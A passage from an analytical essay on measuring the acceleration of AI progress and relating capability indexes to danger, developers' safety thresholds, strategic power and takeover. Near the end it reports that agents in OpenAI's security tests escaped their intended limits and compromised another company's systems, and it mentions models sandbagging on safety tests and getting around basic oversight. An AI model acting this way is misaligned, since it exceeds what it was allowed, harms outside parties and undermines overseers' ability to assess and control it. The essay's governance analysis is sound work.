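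Ho and colleagues also looked for a break in their version of the index. They fitted two connected straight lines and estimated from the data when the slope changed. The (estimated) break was in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. METR's 2025 paper had found a similar change, with the doubling time of the horizon possibly falling from seven months to four, a speedup by a factor of 1.75.

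The apparent speedup in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, possibly because the method allowed the slope to change but not the score to jump. The best model in June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 1.81, and o1-mini scored 2.16 in September, so in three months the frontier advanced by about as much as it would have in a year at the old rate. From o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, it rose at about 0.53 units a year, only 1.5 times the old slope. Epoch AI's later figure of 14 ECI points a year since September 2024 gives a factor of about 1.7. These are rough calculations from a few scores, but they suggest that a jump accounts for part of the apparent doubling.

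A jump may also fit the 80% time horizon better than a lasting change of slope does. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* wrote that the 80% horizon seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as reasoning training expanded, and return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3.

### One artefact counted twice?

Lewis suggests that changes in the tests could explain the acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills those models were best at. If the new tests also separate models more sharply, the same gain in ability produces a larger rise in score.

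METR's task suite also changes from one kind of task to another as difficulty rises. About the easiest quarter of its tasks are single short actions, and most of the rest require many actions in a row. As in the example of the 20-step task, a small improvement on each step can greatly increase success on the whole task. Steady progress would therefore raise the score faster once models had mastered the short tasks, and the trend did steepen at about that point. If this explains the steeper trend, the two measures agree because both switched to harder reasoning tasks, and their agreement would add little to the evidence from either one.

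WeirdML fits this explanation, since it is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply and shows no acceleration. Lewis also expects the maths index to bend less than the ECI because of its mix of tests, and he thinks it does, but he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see. However, a single benchmark like WeirdML could miss a real acceleration in other skills.

Tests with steeper slopes probably can't account for all of the apparent acceleration in the ECI, because the index estimates each benchmark's slope. By Lewis's figures, the index's penalty on steep slopes may exaggerate recent progress by about a third. Correcting for that would still leave an acceleration of nearly 1.5-fold, which would have to come from the choice of skills tested or from real progress.

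nostalgebraist finds that the 2024 break in the ECI came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's models show no such break until late 2025. If the new tests had simply stretched the top of the scale, every company's models should have seemed to accelerate as they reached it. But the difference between the companies could still reflect a bias in the tests towards reasoning models, which OpenAI released first.

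Better data could settle much of this. Researchers could give models from 2023 to 2026 the same set of tasks, covering factual knowledge, vision and reasoning, and publish the results for every question. If the apparent acceleration also showed up in tasks that need little reasoning, a shift towards reasoning tests could not explain it. METR could fit its trend without the short tasks, although the oldest models would then solve almost nothing. A simulation could show whether a switch to sharper tests makes steady progress look like an acceleration.

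### How often the method gives false alarms

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. In a typical set-up, they generated 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years. They doubled the models' rate of improvement at the start of 2027, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at its old pace. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores near 0% or 100%. They then fitted the two-line trend to the frontier models and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a set threshold.

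With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise affected detection time more than any other factor. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations were hardly quicker to detect than a twofold one.

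When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. A method that can place the change in slope wherever it fits best will often find a short stretch that happens to look steep. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in pace, and the method never misses a real doubling. With a 38% false-alarm rate, an alarm should raise that estimate only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

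The ratio they found for 2024 was 1.95, just below their twofold threshold, so it does not count as a detection. The simulation also provides no evidence for or against Lewis's explanation, because the kind of test never changed in the simulated data.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR reported a second apparent doubling in November 2026, this time at Anthropic. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. On the company's in-house index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly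 doubled in pace, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations for the difference, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. nostalgebraist's breakdown suggests a third explanation. If OpenAI's models were already improving faster in 2024, the industry's earlier rate of improvement was higher than Anthropic's, and part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up.

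A company may train its models for the tests in its in-house index. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises this possibility for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first released in spring 2026. But nostalgebraist finds Anthropic's late-2025 break in the public ECI too, so the break does not depend entirely on the company's own tests. Neither index covers loosely defined work well, and METR warns that the result may not extend to such work.

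### Refitting METR's chart

Much of the argument is about whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 followed a line that rose by 13.6 points a year. By Anthropic's calculation, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it, while the later Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned at the time that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

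According to Mowshowitz, the results for public models alone could be explained by a jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. The unreleased models that METR added to the chart do not fit that explanation, and they helped raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, some of these added data points may not be independent. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer dprkay (2026) notes that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and suspects they are other versions of the same models.

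dprkay then fitted a jump and a change of slope together. Without the smaller Sonnet models, the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. When dprkay allowed ten weeks for Mythos to start affecting Anthropic's research, the figure was 1.69. Both fits match the data well, which suggests that progress did speed up but perhaps by less than METR's central estimate. Leaving out Mythos has the opposite effect. The Opus models alone rose by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line, possibly because they were catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs.

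The next year of results may not settle the question. In METR's fit, the index rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15 points a year. At 1.63 times that earlier slope, the index would gain about 25 points in a year, only 4 fewer than METR's line predicts. A return to the old slope would be much easier to detect, because the index would gain only about 15 points.

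The difference still matters for the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which requires a doubling. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed that threshold, while the company told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's interval includes 2, but dprkay's estimates and the 1.4 figure for all developers are below 2.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The clearest public reason is that the investigators saw Anthropic's data on training compute and are confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. This doesn't rule out a jump in compute at Mythos, because a model can use more compute than its predecessors and still be on the long-term trend. METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. In informal polls, which METR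 gave little weight, some staff put the speedup from AI as high as 12-fold.

METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers. One Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but that explanation is redacted in the published report. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and both ranked it among the most important factors.

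The timing also suggests that AI was not the main cause at first. The acceleration began in October 2025, but Anthropic estimates that Claude still led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026. Claude could have helped with work it did not lead, but METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the gains in late 2025. If the cause was reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suggests, each company roughly doubled its pace once, and the frontier as a whole did not double its pace twice.

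Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the compute a company uses for experiments, which can grow faster even when the compute for its main training runs does not. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If R&D compute stays fixed, research labour has to grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress. If compute grows by the same factor as labour, each only has to double, and labour then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand the two together, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. On that assumption, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. He concludes that this strengthens the case for regulating R&D compute, since restricting it would slow progress even if AI kept making researchers faster.

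## Relating capability measures to danger: strategic power and thresholds

AI need not become more dangerous at the same rate as its general ability improves. A model that gains 10 points on a general index by getting better at translation, geometry and spreadsheets is hardly more dangerous than before. If the next model gains only 2 points but can now find flaws in the software that runs power stations, it is much more dangerous. Danger also depends on who can use a model, what safeguards it has, how many copies are running and how well everyone else is prepared. For example, a model becomes less dangerous once engineers have fixed the flaws it can find, even though its score stays the same.

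### Strategic power

Strategic power is the ability to prevail over rivals, which may be companies, states or, in the scenarios that worry many safety researchers most, an AI system and the people trying to control it. Unlike a test score, strategic power is relative, so if every developer's models improve equally, none of them gains power over the others. It also depends on resources and deployment. A company with the best model may have so few chips that a rival with a slightly worse model gets ten times as much work done. An army that has built a mediocre model into its planning may gain more from it than from a better one still in a laboratory.

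A lead of a few months gives a bigger advantage when progress is faster. If two rivals' AI labour grows 3× a year, a three-month lead means the leader has 1.3 times as much as the other. At 25× a year, which is MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate for AI research effort, the leader has 2.2 times as much, and at 1,000× a year, 5.6 times as much.

How much such an advantage matters depends on the contest. Economists who study conflict often use the formula

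chance of winning = A^k / (A^k + B^k)

where A and B are the two sides' strengths and k describes how much extra strength counts. If k is 0, strength makes no difference and each side wins half the time.

| Leader's strength relative to its rival | Chance of winning, k = 0.2 | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 50% | 52% | 62% |
| 2.2× | 54% | 69% | 98% |
| 10× | 61% | 91% | Over 99.9% |

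Nuclear deterrence resembles the k = 0.2 case, because a country with a few missiles that would survive an attack can deter one with thousands. A market in which nearly all customers buy the best product is closer to k = 5. Nobody knows the value of k for a struggle between AI developers, and it probably differs between hacking, trade and war. The same gap on a capability index could therefore make the leader nearly certain to win or give it almost no advantage.

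### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, in which a project's lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to dominate the world completely. Bostrom argued that how likely this is depends on the speed of takeoff. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead will probably complete its takeoff before the next project begins one. It could then use its AI to widen the lead and stop its competitors. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if takeoff lasts months or years.

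Davidson's median forecast of about three years falls in that uncertain range. If progress were steady, a front-runner with a six-month lead would be only a sixth of the way through takeoff when its nearest rival began. If most of the progress came in the last few months, the same lead could be enough.

Critics doubt that a leader in AI could keep its advantage or turn it into control. Rivals can join forces, steal the leader's model, hire the people who built it or train their own models on its outputs. Control also requires factories, raw materials and soldiers as well as intelligence, and the leading company depends on a government that could take it over. These doubts have some historical support, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not gain control over the Soviet Union.

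That example is weaker than it looks, because the United States had few bombs at first and its leaders chose not to use them against the Soviet Union. Unlike bombs, AI may also help to build better versions of itself. The objections about factories and armies are stronger against a sudden takeover by a single company than against one by a state, which already has both. A lead too small for world domination might still be enough for a coup in one country. Kokotajlo also argued that people could lose control long before economic growth picks up.

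Nobody can measure strategic power directly, so analysts use proxies. The leader's margin in months is easy to understand, but release dates may not reflect it. A side's share of the world's computing power indicates how many copies of an AI system it could run, though most of those chips may be serving customers. Total AI labour is a closer proxy for strategic power, but it leaves out weapons, allies and the willingness to act.

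Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a proxy based on research: a capability threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress might upset the global balance of power. The policy names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, the company tests for this ability only in AI research, partly because it is easier to assess there. This is a reasonable place to start, since faster AI research could speed up everything else, but a developer's models could fall below the threshold in AI research while already transforming weapons design.

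### What the developers' thresholds require

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next threshold. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry.

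Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The argument has merit, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic still promises to delay its work in certain situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But the promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. This commitment therefore depends on Anthropic's strategic position as well as its models' capabilities.

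The current version, 3.4, also has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and another covers models that could replace the rare specialists needed to design new ones. A further threshold covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage and make a later catastrophe more likely.

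OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases such a model. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development too.

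Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" for misuse and for AI research. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and reviews it before releasing the model. The reviewers may consider that another company's public model has the same ability and weaker protections. In September 2025, the company added a critical level for harmful manipulation and extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). In April 2026, it added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less extreme risks, including models stealthy enough to get around basic oversight.

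The three companies define danger from AI research differently. The security levels in the table come from the research institute RAND's scale for protecting a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to copy to steal the model.

| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What crossing it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause | Outside review if the public risk report is heavily redacted |
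| OpenAI, High | The effect equals giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security level 3 and a safety case |
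| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Security level 4 and a safety case |

If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, the company is about at its own threshold. It would arguably be past Google DeepMind's acceleration level, which isn't quantified, but far from OpenAI's fivefold criterion. The baselines also differ. OpenAI compares progress with the pace in 2024, while Anthropic uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

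Anthropic (2026) explained in April that "double" meant double the progress in AI's overall capabilities, not double the productivity of researchers. The current policy gives an example in effective compute. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold, because two ninefold increases would occur in one year.

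### Astra crosses a Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of new test results, it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

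OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. By 18 August it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of Astra's results, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Safeguards therefore reduce the AI labour a company can get from its chips.

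On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. Two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, the company released it with stronger protections against harmful use, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. Crossing the Critical threshold led to partial pauses and added safeguards, but not to a general halt. This may have been the right decision, but the 2025 framework had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, so outsiders had no standard set in advance for judging the ones OpenAI chose.

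OpenAI has since moved towards rules that apply whether or not a model has reached a capability threshold. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company also plans to revise the Preparedness Framework.

### The European Union's compute threshold

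The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold by training compute rather than ability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can continue its work, but must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act gives the Commission power to fine developers from August 2026.

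Unlike the results of any test of ability, the amount of compute a developer will use is roughly known before training begins. But the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. Legislators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 operations in 2023. If algorithms have since become 3× as efficient each year, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations by using about 4×10^23, which is far below the threshold. At 10× a year, 10^22 would be enough.

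The largest training runs have probably passed the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it cannot distinguish among the most powerful systems. It also leaves out the computing power a model uses for reasoning after its release. Training compute is therefore a poor measure of danger, but regulators can use it as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely. OpenAI uses it in roughly this way. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, relies on compute thresholds, but its own Preparedness Framework does not.

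### How much warning a threshold gives

A warning level is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year and the warning level is 5 points below a known danger level. The warning then comes 5/15 of a year, or four months, before the danger level is reached. If measurement error is 3 points either way, the warning may come 3/15 of a year, or 2.4 months, too early or too late.

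| Growth of the index | Warning with an exact reading | Reading 3 points too low | Reading 3 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 4 months | 1.6 months | 6.4 months |
| 30 points a year | 2 months | 0.8 months | 3.2 months |

Doubling the growth rate halves both the warning and the uncertainty about its timing. The second effect is no comfort to a company that needs three months to install new security, because at 30 points a year it has enough time only if the reading happens to be nearly 3 points too high. To be safe, the gap between the two levels should be at least

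growth rate × time needed + measurement error

If preparation takes three months, the warning level must be at least 6.75 points below the danger level at the slower rate and 10.5 points below it at the faster one. A warning level that was adequate last year can therefore be too close to the danger level this year, even if neither level has changed.

The calculation assumes continuous testing. If evaluators run the tests every three months, a model may cross the warning level the day after a test, which cuts a four-month warning to one month. At 30 points a year, the index gains 7.5 points between tests, so it could pass both levels in that time. The same can happen when a new model is released, since it may score 8 points higher than the last. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months but also promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable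 model.

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to this arithmetic. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If faster progress makes the safety buffer inadequate, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds.

Measuring the buffer is harder than adjusting it. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If effective compute grows 12× a year, a sixfold increase takes almost nine months, or a little over four if progress is twice as fast. But Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish a buffer.

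### The case for lines and the case for slopes

The main argument for thresholds is that the decisions they inform are mostly yes or no, such as whether to release a model. A company that sets its conditions for release beforehand is less likely to talk itself into a release when a competitor is about to launch and investors are waiting. Some harms also require a minimum level of skill. An attack with 20 essential steps almost always fails when the attacker gets 80% of steps right, so improvements may add little danger until the success rate on each step is high.

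Capability thresholds are partly arbitrary. A model just below a threshold is almost as dangerous as one just above it, yet the second may need months of extra work before release. Developers can also move a threshold when it becomes inconvenient, and critics may suspect this when a policy changes just as models approach its limits.

Risks below a threshold can also add up. If 10,000 people who want to carry out an attack have access to a fairly weak model that raises each one's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, the model adds one expected attack. A much stronger model that raises the chance by a full percentage point, but reaches only 50 of these people because the company checks its customers, adds half an expected attack. A rule based only on the model's skill would put its strictest limits on the stronger model, even though it adds fewer expected attacks. Google DeepMind's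 tracked levels reduce this problem by adding a lower threshold, though smaller risks can still accumulate beneath it.

A continuous scale avoids these sharp cutoffs and gives more notice, because people can see a trend long before it reaches any particular threshold. However, if an index rises from 160 to 165, the company still has to decide whether that calls for new safeguards, and it can find a reason to put off the decision at every point on the scale.

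A company could use both a general index and tests for dangerous skills. It could run the tests each time the index rises by 3 points and base its safeguards on the results. Testing would then become more frequent as progress sped up, from about every ten weeks at 15 points a year to about every five weeks at 30. Google DeepMind already does something similar. It uses a model's size, origin and general benchmark scores, among other things, to judge whether a new version has improved enough to need another full assessment.

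OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more ambitious combination in November 2026. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not exceed a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

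A limit on pretraining perplexity alone would leave a serious gap, because developers could stay within it and still make their models much more capable through reinforcement learning. The limit would even encourage them to do so. Pachocki's "other measurements" could close this gap, depending on what they are. Developers would also have to agree on which text to use to measure perplexity.

A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Like strategic power, this is a relative measure, but the comparison is with humanity rather than a rival company. The statement also asks developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond successive capability thresholds. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain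 in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that rises over time can still hold a company back, but OpenAI's statement gives no level for the limit, so it cannot do so yet.

### Do general measures predict dangerous abilities?

An index's usefulness as an early warning depends on how closely it tracks dangerous skills. The evidence is best for autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without help, because the ECI tracks METR's time horizons fairly closely.

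Even a fit that close leaves too much error for a precise warning. Suppose an index explains 85% of the variation in some dangerous skill, as the ECI did for the logarithm of the time horizon, and models' scores on that skill have a standard deviation of 15 points. The typical error in predicting one model's score is then 15 × √0.15, or about 6 points, which is larger than the 5-point gap in the warning example. A model could therefore pass the danger level before the index reached the warning level.

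Long time horizons have also been a poor guide to how much research AI takes over. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, when Anthropic estimated that its models led less than 1% of its AI research and development. By August that share had grown at least 26-fold, to 26%, while the company's in-house index had risen steadily by only about 15 points. Some of the growth in the share may reflect staff adopting the tools, but adoption also affects danger.

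The same model showed the limits of direct tests. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic could not have replaced that judgement with better general scores.

In cybersecurity, general ability and danger have risen together. OpenAI published perplexity scores for its own models for the first time alongside Pachocki's essay. According to Stanciuc, the scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. (Ordinary perplexity cannot go below 1, so these figures must be on a different scale.) As the scores fell, the models first became fluent in conversation, then reached expert level in cybersecurity, and most recently produced results on open problems in mathematics. This order is consistent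 with a link between better text prediction and dangerous skill, but OpenAI matched the skills to the scores after the skills had appeared. A test of the link would be to use an unfinished model's perplexity to predict which cybersecurity tests it will pass.

The general index was a similarly loose guide to Astra's danger. Astra had the highest score on the public ECI at the time, though by only 2 points, and was also the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so its ranking was consistent with its danger. But a score of 166 does not in itself show that a model can break into well-defended systems. OpenAI determined that Astra had reached that point from cybersecurity tests and expert assessments.

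Biology shows a larger mismatch. In the version of the ECI with four abilities, every model since 2023 has scored above all the groups of people in scientific knowledge. Yet in June 2025, OpenAI described its models as only approaching the High threshold for biology. Someone who used the knowledge score to measure biological danger would have warned of it about two years before OpenAI did. OpenAI may have been too slow, but its threshold concerns practical help to novices, which an exam does not measure. Answering exam questions is easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work, where materials spoil and mistakes may not show for days.

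Test scores can also be too low. OpenAI's framework covers possible sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on safety tests than it would in real use. In that case, OpenAI would find tests that overcome the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. Google DeepMind notes that criminals or foreign governments may also put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the company's testers did. A general index has the same weakness because each score in it depends on the effort put into testing.

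The danger from a model depends on how many copies are running and how they tend to behave, as well as on what each copy can do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July 2026, agents in the company's own security tests escaped their intended limits and compromised another company's systems without instructions to target it. Two models with identical index scores could differ a hundredfold both in how many copies have internet access and in how often those copies exceed their instructions. Developers can count the copies and use monitoring to estimate how often this happens. Publishing both figures next to a capability curve would help readers judge near-term danger more than a more precise index score would.
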